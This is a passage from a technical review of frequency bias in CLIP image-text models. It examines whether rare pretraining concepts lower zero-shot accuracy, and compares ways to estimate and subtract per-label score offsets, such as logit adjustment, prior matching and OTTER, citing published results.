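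The *Let It Wag!* test set covers the 290 concepts that were rarest across the pretraining sets, such as "wormsnake" and "tropical kingbird". All 40 CLIP models tested were less accurate on it than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. The gap narrowed among the larger models, where each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on *Let It Wag!*.

Wen and colleagues measured the same relationship in 41 open CLIP models, trained on 12 million to 2.5 billion image-text pairs. They used the rank correlation between the frequency and accuracy of ImageNet classes because the frequencies are so skewed that the ordinary correlation coefficient can fail even on a log scale. The correlation shrank as the training data grew, and it was already weak for models trained on 400 million pairs or more.

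These two findings are compatible, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy within bins of similarly frequent concepts before drawing their lines, which removes most of the scatter between concepts. If log frequency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.3 across individual classes, the averages of bins with 50 classes each would correlate at about 0.9. When Wen and colleagues binned their own results, the rare classes also had lower accuracy on average, but accuracy varied widely within each bin.

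The spread in accuracy is clearest among the rarest classes. Wen and colleagues found 29 ImageNet classes with fewer than 10 matching captions in YFCC-15M. CLIP trained on that dataset reached at least 50% accuracy on 12 of them and averaged about 48% over all 29. It got 72% on "potter's wheel", which has one matching caption, and 48% on "kuvasz", a dog breed with none. The count surely missed some captions, but these classes are still rare. If frequency determined accuracy, accuracy would be near zero on all 29.

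CLIP can probably manage this because it also learns from other captions. When Wen and colleagues trained CLIP from scratch on only about 450,000 images and cut the rare classes to one example or none, it failed on those classes. It did far better on them when they gave it the text encoder from a pretrained CLIP model, which had already learned something about what the class names meant.

**Newer results.** The most useful recent experiment changes the training frequencies directly. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-Training*, grouped the images in a filtered version of DataComp into 50,000 clusters by visual similarity. They then drew training examples so that a cluster's share grew with its size to the power 0.2. A cluster 1,000 times as big as another therefore supplied only about 4 times as many examples.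 They compared this with random sampling, using the same architecture and the same number of training examples:

| Sampling | ImageNet | *Let It Wag!* |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 66.2% | 36.2% |
| Rebalanced clusters | 69.2% | 46.5% |

Accuracy rose by 10.3 points on the rare concepts and by 3.0 points on ImageNet. In smaller runs, accuracy on *Let It Wag!* was 5.1% with an exponent of 2, which makes large clusters even more dominant, and 13.4% with random sampling. The mix of training data therefore affects accuracy on rare concepts. Part of the gain may come from training on fewer near-duplicates, which are common in large clusters. The clusters also correspond only roughly to labels.

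Evidence is weaker for newer generative models, which answer in text instead of comparing embeddings. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL on 45 videos for each of 11 emotions. The correlations between each emotion's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and how often the word appears in English books were 0.79 and 0.80.

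Books are a rough proxy for these models' training data, and 11 emotions is a small sample. Agarwal and colleagues saw a similar pattern in video classifiers that don't use text, which they had trained on unbalanced emotion data. One scored 0.70 on happiness and 0.18 on contempt. They take this as support for a frequency effect, but contempt may be harder to see on a face.

### Prediction counts on ImageNet don't follow frequency

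CLIP's predictions on ImageNet are very uneven. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels*, ran CLIP on 1.3 million ImageNet images, spread almost equally over the 1,000 classes. It assigned more than 3,500 images to one class, about three times as many as the class contains. They found similar unevenness on EuroSAT, Food101 and several sets of small images. (They call the classes that CLIP predicts most often "high-frequency", which says nothing about how common those classes are in the pretraining data.)

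Wen and colleagues found that prediction counts on ImageNet were uncorrelated with class frequency across their 41 models, so the over-predicted classes aren't generally the common ones. This fits the ideal contrastive score better than it fits the posterior reading of CLIP's softmax output.

One limit to this result is that the correlations with frequency were stronger on birds, flowers and satellite images, even for models trained on 400 million pairs or more. Wen and colleagues suggest that such images are rare on the web and unlike most other data, so the models can't learn much about them from other images. Frequency bias may therefore exist in specialised domains and be negligible on everyday objects.

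ImageNet's classes include neither "person" nor plain "car", the two labels that Park and colleagues give as examples. ImageNet also assigns only one label to each image, so its prediction counts can't show how high "person" scores on a photo of a street with no people in it.

**Why contrastive training might remove the bias.** Wen and colleagues tested whether the small set of classes in each batch keeps CLIP from favouring common ones. They trained an ordinary supervised classifier on ImageNet images that have Flickr captions, letting only a random subset of the classes compete at each training step. With smaller subsets, the number of predictions for each class depended less on its frequency, and the dependence fell to roughly that of a CLIP model trained on captions made from class names. The smallest subsets reduced it most, but subsets of about 100 of the 1,000 classes worked best overall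 because they also improved accuracy.

Wen and colleagues explain this as something like dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it doesn't rely too heavily on any of them. The derivation of the ideal score suggests another reason. The candidates at each training step were the classes of the images in the batch plus extra classes drawn in proportion to their frequency. Common classes therefore served as wrong answers more often, which pushes their scores down. But drawing the extra classes uniformly gave only slightly worse results, so frequency-weighted drawing can't be the whole explanation.

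More descriptive captions and more data made CLIP's predictions less dependent on frequency and raised accuracy. Extreme imbalance in the training set increased that dependence.

**Confusion between similar classes.** Wang and colleagues attribute the uneven counts on ImageNet to similarity between classes, which could explain them if frequency doesn't. They compared the average CLIP image embedding of each class and found that the 10 classes CLIP predicted least often mostly had close neighbours, unlike the 10 it predicted most often. Wen and colleagues found that models trained on 400 million pairs or more failed on classes that were close to a few others but well separated from most.

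Similarity alone can't produce uneven counts, though. If CLIP confused two spiders equally often in both directions, each would still get the right number of predictions. One label must also have an advantage, and similarity makes a small advantage matter more. Suppose an offset of 0.01 favours one label over another. If the correct label usually leads by 0.05, the offset changes almost nothing, but if it usually leads by 0.005, CLIP assigns most of the other label's images to the favoured one. Similarity therefore explains which classes lose many images to an offset, but not where the offset comes from.

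Wang and colleagues did not suspect the pretraining data, which they describe as approximately balanced because OpenAI collected roughly equal numbers of pairs for each of 500,000 search queries. Parashar and colleagues dispute that this balances the concepts. They examined the published query statistics of MetaCLIP, an open model built with a similar recipe and a limit of 20,000 pairs per query. More than half of its queries had fewer than 50 pairs, because the web doesn't contain more. Queries also overlap, as "sneaker" and "running shoes" do, and pictures that match "keyboard" often show a mouse. So unbalanced data could have caused some of the offsets that Wang and colleagues saw, although the prediction counts in the later study show little sign of it on ImageNet.

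Wen and colleagues also suspect ImageNet itself. Its classes differ in difficulty, and some, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", are practically the same, so no amount of training data would let a model separate them reliably.

### The gap between 78.0% and 57.2%

The figures cited for frequency bias often come from Zhu and colleagues, who report that a zero-shot CLIP model gets 78.0% accuracy on the head classes of ImageNet, 69.8% on the middle classes and 57.2% on the tail classes. To form these groups, they estimated a prior from CLIP's own predictions on labelled ImageNet images, sorted the classes by it, and cut the list into thirds. They attribute the gap to skewed pretraining data, but they didn't count how often the classes occur in that data.

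Sorting classes by estimated prior would produce an accuracy gap between head and tail even if the offsets were random numbers unrelated to frequency. A class that CLIP predicts too often gets a high estimated prior, and it also tends to have high accuracy because a classifier biased towards a class rarely misses it. In the spider example, CLIP labels 80 spider images as "person" and has 96% accuracy on the "person" class, so this method would put "person" at the head even if it were the rarest label in the pretraining data.

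Part of the gap is probably due to some classes being harder. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ImageNet's training images, which are close to balanced, its accuracy on the same two groups was 83.6% and 77.3%. They attribute the remaining 6.3 points to bias inherited from pretraining, but it's at least as plausible that the bottom third contains more classes that are hard for any model.

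Parashar and colleagues counted class frequency and found gaps of 9.6 and 7.0 points on ImageNet, less than half of the 20.8 points here. The comparison is rough because the models differ, and because Parashar and colleagues compared the rarest fifth of classes with the rest instead of the bottom third with the top third. Still, it suggests that much of the larger gap is unrelated to how common the classes are.

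Zhu and colleagues say that their estimate captures only the bias that matters for images like those in the test set, not the label prior of the whole pretraining set. Interpreted this way, the figures are good evidence that some classes have higher offsets than others on ImageNet, but they don't show why.

### Scores on images without the label

A direct test of frequency bias would need images on which people had marked every label as present or absent. One would then average each label's scores over the images without it and compare these averages with the labels' caption counts. The results above are all accuracies, combined scores such as F1, or prediction counts, so none of them settles the question.

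The closest thing to a direct measurement is a small side experiment by Zhu and colleagues. They used an OpenCLIP model to estimate the average score of eight animal labels over the first 20,000 images in LAION-400M. Most web images show none of these animals, so each average should be close to the label's score when the animal is absent. For comparison, they estimated the same labels' offsets from labelled photographs and from labelled sketches, with 50 images per class in each style. They shifted each of the three sets of values so that "dog" had the same value in all of them, so only the differences between labels are meaningful.

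| Label | LAION-400M images | Photographs | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.059 |
| cat | 0.039 | 0.041 | 0.043 |
| squirrel | 0.043 | 0.047 | 0.063 |
| tiger | 0.053 | 0.055 | 0.061 |
| elephant | 0.043 | 0.048 | 0.067 |
| horse | 0.062 | 0.062 | 0.042 |
| pig | 0.061 | 0.060 | 0.047 |
| bird | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.056 |

Zhu and colleagues call these numbers logits, but they are probably cosine similarities. Subtracting the LAION values from the sketch scores lowered accuracy from 92.25% to 89.50%, and differences of 0.03 could hardly do that if the scores were scaled logits. If they are similarities, "horse" scores 0.034 higher than "bird" on ordinary web images, an offset large enough that a single threshold would treat the two labels quite differently.

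The scores don't seem to follow label frequency. "Cat" and "bird" have the lowest scores, though they are probably more common in web captions than "pig" and "tiger", which score much higher. The frequency comparison is a guess because Zhu and colleagues give no counts, and eight labels would be too few to establish a trend anyway.

The offsets also change with the kind of image. "Horse" has the highest offset of the eight on web images and the lowest on sketches. A label has only one overall frequency in the pretraining data, so that frequency can't explain both. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the offset depends on the label's frequency within a style, since an animal can be common in photographs and rare in drawings. Testing that would require counting labels separately for each style. Either way, a threshold that suits "horse" on photographs would probably be too strict on sketches.

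## Estimating the label prior from labelled images and subtracting it

If a label scores too high on every image, the obvious fix is to subtract a constant from its scores. Logit adjustment subtracts the logarithm of the label prior. For an ordinary classifier, the prior comes from counting the training labels. CLIP's captions have no labels to count, so Zhu and colleagues estimate the prior from CLIP's behaviour on a set of labelled images. Subtracting their estimate raises average zero-shot accuracy by about 1 to 3 percentage points, but the estimate may have little to do with label frequency.

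### Where the log prior comes from

Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, derive the correction from Bayes' rule. They assume label shift, meaning that labels become more or less common between training and use while the images of each label look the same. Write $\pi_l$ for the prior of label $l$ in the training data and $p(x\mid l)$ for the probability of drawing image $x$ from the images of that label. In the training data,

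$$p_{\text{train}}(l\mid x) = \frac{\pi_l\, p(x\mid l)}{\sum_k \pi_k\, p(x\mid k)}$$

In a collection where all labels are equally common, the priors cancel and the probability of a label is proportional to $p(x\mid l)$ alone, which is proportional to $p_{\text{train}}(l\mid x)/\pi_l$. A classifier trained with a softmax loss learns scores $f_l(x)$ whose softmax approximates $p_{\text{train}}(l\mid x)$. Dividing a probability by $\pi_l$ means subtracting $\log \pi_l$ from the score, so the corrected classifier chooses

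$$\arg\max_l \; f_l(x) - \log \pi_l$$

Suppose 99% of the training images show sheep and 1% show goats, and the classifier gives a photograph a 5% chance of showing a goat. Without a correction, it answers "sheep". But 5% is five times the goats' share of the training data, while 95% is slightly below the sheep's share, so the corrected classifier answers "goat". If the user's collection has as many goats as sheep, the photograph has an 84% chance of showing a goat.

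The correction minimises the balanced error, which is the average of the per-class error rates. The ordinary error rate is a poor measure on unbalanced data, because if 99% of the images show sheep, a classifier that always answers "sheep" is right 99% of the time.

The correction makes predictions worse if the user's images are as unbalanced as the training data, because 19 out of 20 photographs like the one above would then show sheep. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found this kind of trade-off in models that classify cells. Training with logit adjustment identified more of the rare cells but had the lowest precision on rare classes of the six training losses compared. A user who knows each label's share of the target images can allow for this by adding the logarithm of that share to the label's corrected score.

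Menon and colleagues also multiply the log prior by a number $\tau$. Subtracting $\tau \log \pi_l$ picks the same label as dividing all the scores by $\tau$ and then subtracting the full log prior, so $\tau$ acts as a temperature. This helps because the derivation needs true probabilities, and networks are often overconfident. *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022) states formally that logit adjustment gives unbiased predictions only if the model's confidence is calibrated on its training distribution.

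They tested the correction on networks trained with unbalanced image sets. In the two CIFAR sets, the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. These are the balanced errors, in per cent:

| Dataset | No correction | $\tau = 1$ | Best $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (unbalanced) | 27.2 | 22.6 | 19.1 |
| CIFAR-100 (unbalanced) | 61.6 | 58.2 | 57.9 |
| ImageNet (unbalanced) | 53.1 | 49.7 | 49.6 |
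| iNaturalist (species) | 38.7 | 34.0 | 33.8 |

The correction removed 3 to 5 points of error at no training cost. Tuning $\tau$ mattered only on CIFAR-10.

The prior can also go into the training loss, so that the network learns balanced scores directly. Menon and colleagues warn against also subtracting it after training, because this distorts scores that are already free of the prior. Subtraction would distort CLIP's scores in the same way if they came close to the ideal contrastive score, which is already free of the prior.

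### Estimating a prior that nobody can count

Caption searches give rough frequencies for CLIP's labels, but even an exact count may be the wrong thing to subtract. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that a network of limited capacity doesn't learn the true probabilities, so its effective prior differs from the class frequencies and is better estimated from its own predictions. *Generalised Balanced Softmax* (2026) likewise bases its correction on predicted probabilities averaged over a finite training set.

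Zhu and colleagues give two ways to estimate CLIP's effective prior, which they write as a list of shares $q_1,\dots,q_K$. Both need labelled images.

The more direct way is to search for the shares that give the fewest errors on the labelled images after subtracting $\log q_l$ from each label's scaled score. The search starts with all shares equal and adjusts them by gradient descent for 2,000 steps, keeping them non-negative and summing to 1.

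Those two constraints don't restrict the search, because exponentiating and rescaling turns any list of offsets into positive shares that add up to 1. The rescaling shifts all the scores equally, so it changes no decision. The search therefore fits one bias term per label, which a zero-shot classifier lacks, and a good result doesn't show that these terms reflect a prior.

The other way, which an extended version of the paper added, relies more on theory. Let $P_{ij}$ be the average softmax share that CLIP gives label $i$ on images whose true label is $j$. If CLIP's softmax output is the probability of each label under the pretraining prior, then averaging it over the pretraining images must give back that prior. Sorting those images by their true labels turns the average into

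$$q_i = \sum_{j=1}^{K} P_{ij}\, q_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad q = Pq$$

This is usable because, under label shift, the user can measure $P$ on any labelled images of the same classes. To solve the equation, the program starts with $q_i = 1/K$, multiplies by $P$, rescales the result to add up to 1, and repeats until the absolute changes in the shares add up to less than $10^{-4}$ or it has run 500 rounds. The same procedure finds the stationary distribution of a Markov chain, which is the long-run share of time that a random process spends in each state.

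### A two-class example

Suppose CLIP gives class 1 an average probability of 0.95 on images of class 1 and 0.20 on images of class 2. Its average probabilities for class 2 are then 0.05 and 0.80, and

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.20 \\ 0.05 & 0.80 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first row of $q = Pq$ is $q_1 = 0.95\,q_1 + 0.20\,(1-q_1)$, so $q_1 = 0.20/0.25 = 0.80$. Class 1 therefore has an offset of $\log(0.80/0.20) = 1.39$ relative to class 2, or about 0.014 in cosine similarity at a logit scale of 100.

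The simpler method of averaging CLIP's predictions over all the labelled images can underestimate the offset. If the two classes have equally many images, the average for class 1 is $(0.95+0.20)/2 = 0.575$. This gives an offset of $\log(0.575/0.425) = 0.30$, less than a quarter of the right value.

The average prediction equals the prior only over images with the same mix of labels as the pretraining data. Here that mix is four images of class 1 to one of class 2, whereas the labelled set has one to one. Adding more labelled images in the same proportions would only bring the estimate closer to 0.575, which is why Zhu and colleagues call simple averaging inconsistent. For two classes, they show that it misses by

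$$q_1 - \hat q_1 = \left(q_1 - \tfrac12\right)(P_{11} - P_{12})$$

which is $0.30 \times 0.75 = 0.225$ in the example. The second factor is larger the better the model tells the classes apart, so averaging works worst for good classifiers. A perfect classifier would give an average of 0.5 whatever its prior was.

Simple averaging on a balanced set is also the first round of the iteration above. The later rounds give 0.631, 0.673 and so on, and the program stops in round 27 at 0.80.

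Zhu and colleagues tested this on a case where they knew the true prior. They took two classes from CIFAR-10, discarded images so that one class made up between 10% and 90% of the total, and trained a network on the rest. Using only the test images, both of their methods closely recovered the training prior, while simple averaging was far off. The network was an ordinary classifier, so its softmax output should approximate the posterior that the theory requires. The test therefore confirms the algebra but doesn't show that it applies to CLIP.

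### How many labelled images the estimate needs

In the two-class case, the equation reduces to $q_1/q_2 = P_{12}/P_{21}$. The estimate depends on the two small probabilities that CLIP gives to the wrong class, so a few unusual images can change it a lot. Suppose CLIP gives class 1 a probability of 0 instead of 0.95 on one of 16 class 1 images. $P_{21}$ then rises from 0.05 to about 0.11, and the offset falls from 1.39 to 0.60.

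Zhu and colleagues prove that with $N$ labelled images per class, and with probability at least $1-\delta$, the total absolute error of the estimate satisfies

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} |\hat q_i - q_i| \;\le\; c\,\sqrt{\frac{K^2}{2N}\,\ln\frac{2K^2}{\delta}}$$

where $c$ depends on $P$. The error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many images. The bound says nothing useful about the actual size of the error, though. Two lists of shares can never differ by more than 2 in total, and for ImageNet with 16 images per class and $\delta = 0.05$ the square root alone is about 740. Getting it below 2 would take some 2 million images per class.

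The method does much better than the bound in practice. One likely reason is that the estimate is least reliable for pairs of labels that CLIP rarely confuses, and an error in the offset between those labels changes few predictions.

With labelled images, the user can also count how often each class occurs, which removes the ambiguity Tang and colleagues point out between a name that scores too low and a class that is really rare in their images.

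### What the estimated prior measures

If CLIP's scores were ideal contrastive scores, its softmax output would be the posterior under a uniform label prior, and averaging that output over a balanced set would give every label a probability of $1/K$. A uniform prior would then solve the equation whatever the pretraining frequencies were, and the correction would have no effect.

If the estimated shares differ by more than sampling noise, CLIP's scores have per-label offsets on those images. In *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025) used the search method to estimate shares for the 365 scene labels in Places365. The largest share was 57.5 times the smallest for CLIP, 63.3 times for OpenCLIP and 60.2 times for MetaCLIP. A factor of 60 corresponds to an offset of 4.1, or 0.04 in cosine similarity. The true range is probably narrower,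 because the largest and smallest of 365 noisy estimates tend to be too extreme.

These ratios don't show that the offsets come from frequency. MetaCLIP's factor is about the same as the other two despite its cap on pairs per search query, though that cap may have been too weak to matter. Zhu and colleagues did not compare each label's estimated share with its number of captions, which would be the natural test.

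### How much accuracy the correction adds

Zhu and colleagues tested the correction on 11 image datasets, using a small CLIP model (ResNet-50) and 16 labelled images per class. Average zero-shot accuracy was 59.1% without a correction, 60.7% with the search and 62.0% with the stationary-distribution estimate. Both methods raised accuracy on every dataset. The stationary-distribution estimate's largest gain was 6.4 points, on the EuroSAT satellite images, and it gained 3.6 points on car models. The search was slightly more accurate on ImageNet, at 62.3% against 61.9%.

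Other methods gain about as much on ImageNet from the same images. CoOp, which uses labelled images to learn a better prompt, also reached 61.9% with 16 images per class. But CoOp's prompt lowered accuracy on several variants of ImageNet, for example from 60.6% to 54.2% on a set of artistic renderings. Other prompt-tuning methods reached 63.0% and 63.5% on ImageNet itself, so a per-label offset isn't the best use of 16,000 labelled images if only accuracy on similar images matters.

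An estimate made with one CLIP model also helps others. The next table shows ImageNet accuracy, in per cent, after subtracting an estimate made with the smallest of three models:

| Model | No correction | Search | Stationary distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 (source of the estimate) | 63.2 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | 68.3 | 69.3 | 69.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 75.6 | 76.3 | 76.4 |

Zhu and colleagues expected this because OpenAI trained all three models on the same data. The shared data could explain why the offsets are alike, but so could the shared label names or test images. The two larger models gained less than half as much as the source model, so the offsets are probably partly specific to each model, although more accurate models also have fewer errors to fix.

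All these tests make CLIP choose one label per image, so they don't show whether one threshold would work for every label after applying the same offsets.

**Combining the corrected scores with a fine-tuned model.** The full method, Generalized Logit Adjustment, adds the corrected zero-shot scores to those of a model fine-tuned on the user's labelled data:

$$f_{\text{GLA}}(x) = f_{\text{ft}}(x) - \log \pi_s + f_{\text{zs}}(x) - \log q$$

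where $f_{\text{ft}}$ and $f_{\text{zs}}$ are the scores of the fine-tuned and the zero-shot model and $\pi_s$ is the label prior of the fine-tuning data. On ImageNet with ViT-B/16, fine-tuning gave 81.3%, a standard method of blending the two models' weights gave 81.7%, and the full method gave 82.8%.

Zhu and colleagues prove that no other combination of the two sets of scores does better on balanced data. The proof assumes that the two models' scores are independent once the true class is known. This can't be exactly true, because the fine-tuned model starts out as a copy of the zero-shot one and blurred photographs are hard for both. Still, when Zhu and colleagues varied the weights, equal weights worked best, as the proof predicts.

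### Averaging scores over pretraining images

Another approach, which needs no labels, averages a text's scores on a random sample of web images and uses that average as the text's offset. *A Simple Zero-shot Prompt Weighting Technique to Improve Prompt Ensembling* (Allingham, Ren and colleagues, 2023) introduced it to give more weight to the prompt templates that suit a dataset. The pool had 247 templates, such as "a photo of a {}." and "satellite view of a {}."

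Allingham and colleagues first scored each template by taking its highest similarity to each test image across all classes, then averaging over the images. This favoured templates that mention a person. For ImageNet, the top ten included "a example of a person using {}.", although the word "person" has little to do with most of the classes. They suggested that this happens because words like "person" are frequent in the pretraining captions and because people appear in many test images labelled as something else.

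They therefore subtracted each text's average similarity over two sets of images before scoring the templates: the first 20,000 images of LAION-400M, as a stand-in for CLIP's training data, and the test images. Weighting the templates by the unadjusted scores gave an average accuracy of 66.90% across 16 datasets. Subtracting the LAION average raised it to 67.42%, and subtracting the mean of both averages gave 67.44%, so nearly all the gain came from the LAION images.

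The subtraction affects only the template weights. The final classifier sums the original similarities, so any offsets between labels remain. The half-point gain therefore does not measure what correcting those offsets would achieve.

The more useful result for frequency bias comes from a check they ran on single words, correlating each word's frequency in LAION-400M with its average similarity to ImageNet images. The correlation was 0.09 before the subtraction and −0.03 after it. Judging by the p-values, the check covered roughly 5,000 words, compared with the eight animal labels for which Zhu and colleagues estimated offsets.

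With so many words, a correlation of 0.09 is very unlikely to be chance, and it is positive, as frequency bias predicts. But it means frequency explains less than 1% of the variation in average scores. This ordinary correlation may understate the effect because word frequencies are extremely skewed, so a few very common words can dominate it. Allingham and colleagues consider the remaining −0.03 insignificant, although its p-value is 0.03.

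Zhu and colleagues treat these average scores as good estimates of the log prior, but that's doubtful even if CLIP's scores are log posteriors. The prior is the average of the probabilities, and the average of their logarithms can be much lower than the log of the prior. For example, two labels could both have a prior of 1%. One is a vague word with a probability of 1% on every image. The other names a distinctive object and has a probability near 1 on the 1% of images that show it and 0.0001 on the rest. The average log probability is −4.6 for the vague word and −9.1 for the distinctive object, so subtracting these averages would favour the distinctive label by 4.5 even though the priors are equal.

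### The sketch and photograph test

Zhu and colleagues also tested what happens to accuracy when they subtract the offsets that they had estimated for the eight animal labels. One set of offsets came from the LAION images and the other from their search method, run on 50 labelled images per class in the style of the test images. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

| Offsets subtracted | Photographs | Sketches |
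|---|---|---|
| None | 97.00 | 92.25 |
| Average scores on LAION images | 97.50 | 89.50 |
| Search on labelled images of the same style | 97.75 | 93.00 |

The LAION averages helped on photographs, which make up most web images, but lowered the score on sketches by 2.75 points. The search helped on both. This supports the view that a correction has to come from images like those the user wants to classify.

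The test is small, however. All the accuracies are multiples of 0.25 points, as they would be with 400 test images, and eight classes with 50 images each make 400. In that case, the search's gain on sketches is three images. If the same images were used for both the search and the test, fitting eight offsets could alone produce that gain. The loss from the LAION averages is 11 images, which is better evidence because that estimate didn't use any of the sketches. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) also criticizes averaging over pretraining data because it ignores the difference between those images and the user's.

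### What remains after the correction

Chen and colleagues agree that the correction helps zero-shot CLIP but argue that adjusting scores can't remove the bias that a model inherits from pretraining. They worked with unbalanced versions of ImageNet and Places365, and fine-tuned CLIP by training small added modules while keeping the original network fixed. To see the inherited bias, they sorted the classes by estimated prior. These are the ImageNet results, in per cent:

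| Classifier | Top 30% of classes | Next 30% | Bottom 40% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot, estimated prior subtracted | 83.6 | 70.4 | 53.8 | 69.3 |
| Fine-tuned, fine-tuning prior subtracted | 88.1 | 77.9 | 65.3 | 77.1 |
| Both combined (the full method) | 88.3 | 78.6 | 65.3 | 77.4 |
| Fine-tuned with both priors in the loss | 88.1 | 77.9 | 65.3 | 77.1 |

Even with the estimated prior subtracted, the zero-shot classifier is 30 points less accurate on the bottom group than on the top one, and the gap is 39 points on Places365. Combining this classifier with the fine-tuned model adds only 0.3 points on ImageNet and 0.4 on Places365, so the correction matters much less once a user has fine-tuned CLIP.

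The estimate could be right and still leave this gap, because sorting classes by estimated prior tends to put the easy ones at the top, and the offsets that minimise the total error don't make all classes equally accurate. The gap does show that most of the difference between these groups can't be removed with one number per label.

The last row of the table is the main evidence for the claim that inherited bias resists adjustment. Chen and colleagues added the estimated pretraining prior to a fine-tuning loss that already included the prior of the fine-tuning data, and the results didn't change. But in their procedure this loss shapes only the image representation, and a separate stage then retrains the classifier, which probably removes any per-label offset from the earlier stage. They also found that the choice of loss hardly changed the quality of the representation. Their experiment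 shows that adjusting the loss doesn't improve image features, but it provides little evidence about subtracting the offsets from a finished classifier. That subtraction also worked in their own tests, raising zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by 2.3 to 2.9 points, depending on how many fine-tuning images the classes had.

Another of their experiments suggests that the inherited bias is fairly weak after fine-tuning. They built unbalanced subsets of Places365, giving the most images either to the classes with the highest estimated priors or to those with the lowest. If the inherited bias were strong, giving more images to the low-prior classes should help a lot, but accuracy was 51.2% when those classes had the most images and 50.8% when the high-prior classes did.

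Chen and colleagues propose averaging the predictions of fine-tuned CLIP, OpenCLIP and MetaCLIP models, which favour different classes. Before fine-tuning, the accuracies of any two of the three differed by 10 to 12 points on the average Places365 class, so an offset estimated with one model may not suit another. On the unbalanced version of ImageNet, the average of the three reached 79.6%, against 77.1% for CLIP alone, but required three times the computation. Averaging several models usually raises accuracy regardless of their biases, so the gain is weak evidence that averaging removed an inherited bias.

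## Correcting the bias with unlabelled images

A user with no labelled images can still estimate CLIP's per-label offsets if they know how common each label is in the collection they want to classify. Suppose half the photographs in a folder show dogs and half show cats. If CLIP's softmax gives "dog" an average probability of 66%, its scores for "dog" are probably too high.

This works because a classifier's probabilities, if they are right for a collection, average out to each label's share of that collection. If CLIP's scores are wrong only by one number per label, some set of offsets $w_l$ makes its softmax shares right. The user can therefore look for offsets that satisfy

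$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{e^{\alpha\, s(x_i,l)-w_l}}{\sum_{k} e^{\alpha\, s(x_i,k)-w_k}}=\pi_l\qquad\text{for every label } l$$

where $\pi_l$ is the label's share of the user's $n$ images. Apart from a constant common to all the offsets, there is only one solution. The pretraining data don't appear in the equation, so it corrects offsets of any origin.

Liusie, Manakul and Gales (2023), in *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers*, call this prior matching. They developed it for language models, which can classify a film review by comparing the probabilities of "good" and "bad" as the next word. One word may win only because the model gives it a higher probability in general. To correct this, Liusie and colleagues multiply each word's probability by a weight, which is equivalent to subtracting an offset from its logarithm, and choose the weights that make the words'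 average shares equal.

### Four photographs and two labels

In this invented example, the user knows that two of the four photographs show dogs and two show cats.

| Photograph | Shows | CLIP's share for "dog" | Share after prior matching | Label from OTTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | dog | 95% | 87% | dog |
| B | dog | 80% | 59% | dog |
| C | cat | 70% | 46% | cat |
| D | cat | 20% | 8% | cat |
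| Average | | 66% | 50% | |

CLIP labels photograph C a dog. Prior matching subtracts 1.02 from the scaled score of "dog" on every image, which lowers that label's average share to 50% and changes C's label to "cat". The inconsistent shortcut from the previous section, which uses the logarithm of the average prediction as the offset, subtracts only 0.67 and leaves C at 54% for "dog". Prior matching avoids this error because it recomputes the shares after each adjustment.

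*OTTER* (Shin, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) fixes the number of images per label instead of the average share. It uses optimal transport, which finds the way of moving quantities from sources to destinations that has the lowest total penalty. Each image is a source of size $1/n$, each label is a destination of size $\pi_l$, and the penalty for assigning an image to a label is minus the logarithm of CLIP's share for that label. Of the six ways to call two of the four photographs dogs, choosing A and B has the lowest total penalty, 1.70, followed by A and C at 2.24.

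OTTER also amounts to a per-label correction. By linear programming duality, the optimal assignment gives each image the label with the highest log share after subtracting one number per label. In the example, subtracting any number between 0.85 and 1.39 for "dog" gives the same result. Shin and colleagues use this in R-OTTER, a variant that learns one weight per label from OTTER's output on a first batch and then classifies new images one at a time.

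OTTER provably makes the best possible predictions if the label totals are right, each label's images look the same as in pretraining, and CLIP's softmax output is the true posterior under the pretraining prior. The last condition is the contested reading of the softmax, but the result doesn't depend on it, because the same proof applies to ideal contrastive scores with a uniform prior.

### How much known label shares help

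Liusie and colleagues tested prior matching with FlanT5, a language model trained to follow instructions. For each task they averaged accuracy over six prompts and at least 25 sets of answer words. The "empty input" column shows a version that needs no data. It gives the model the prompt without any text to classify and divides by the resulting probabilities of the answer words. The last column uses labels to find the most accurate weights.

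| Task | Uncorrected | Empty input | Prior matching | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 78.8% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 91.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another (SNLI) | 45.2% | 75.2% | 78.5% | 79.4% |
| Whether two questions mean the same (QQP) | 65.4% | 77.4% | 79.1% | 82.3% |

Prior matching came within about a point of the best weights on five of the six tasks tested. The exception was QQP, probably because its two answers are not equally common. The gains are far larger than any reported for CLIP, but the uncorrected scores include results from many poorly chosen answer words.

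Shin and colleagues tested OTTER with CLIP on 17 image datasets, where it raised accuracy by 4.8 percentage points on average. On four text datasets, with a different model, it gained about 15.5 points. They count it ahead of baselines such as prior matching on 17 of the 21 datasets. An earlier version of the paper lists accuracies in which it beats prior matching on all 21. These are some of the image results:

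| Dataset | CLIP alone | Prior matching | OTTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.3% | 91.3% | 91.7% |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 32.9% | 41.6% | 42.0% |
| Pets | 83.8% | 82.0% | 88.8% |
| ImageNet | 60.2% | 53.6% | 62.9% |
| Caltech256 (objects) | 79.8% | 9.5% | 87.0% |
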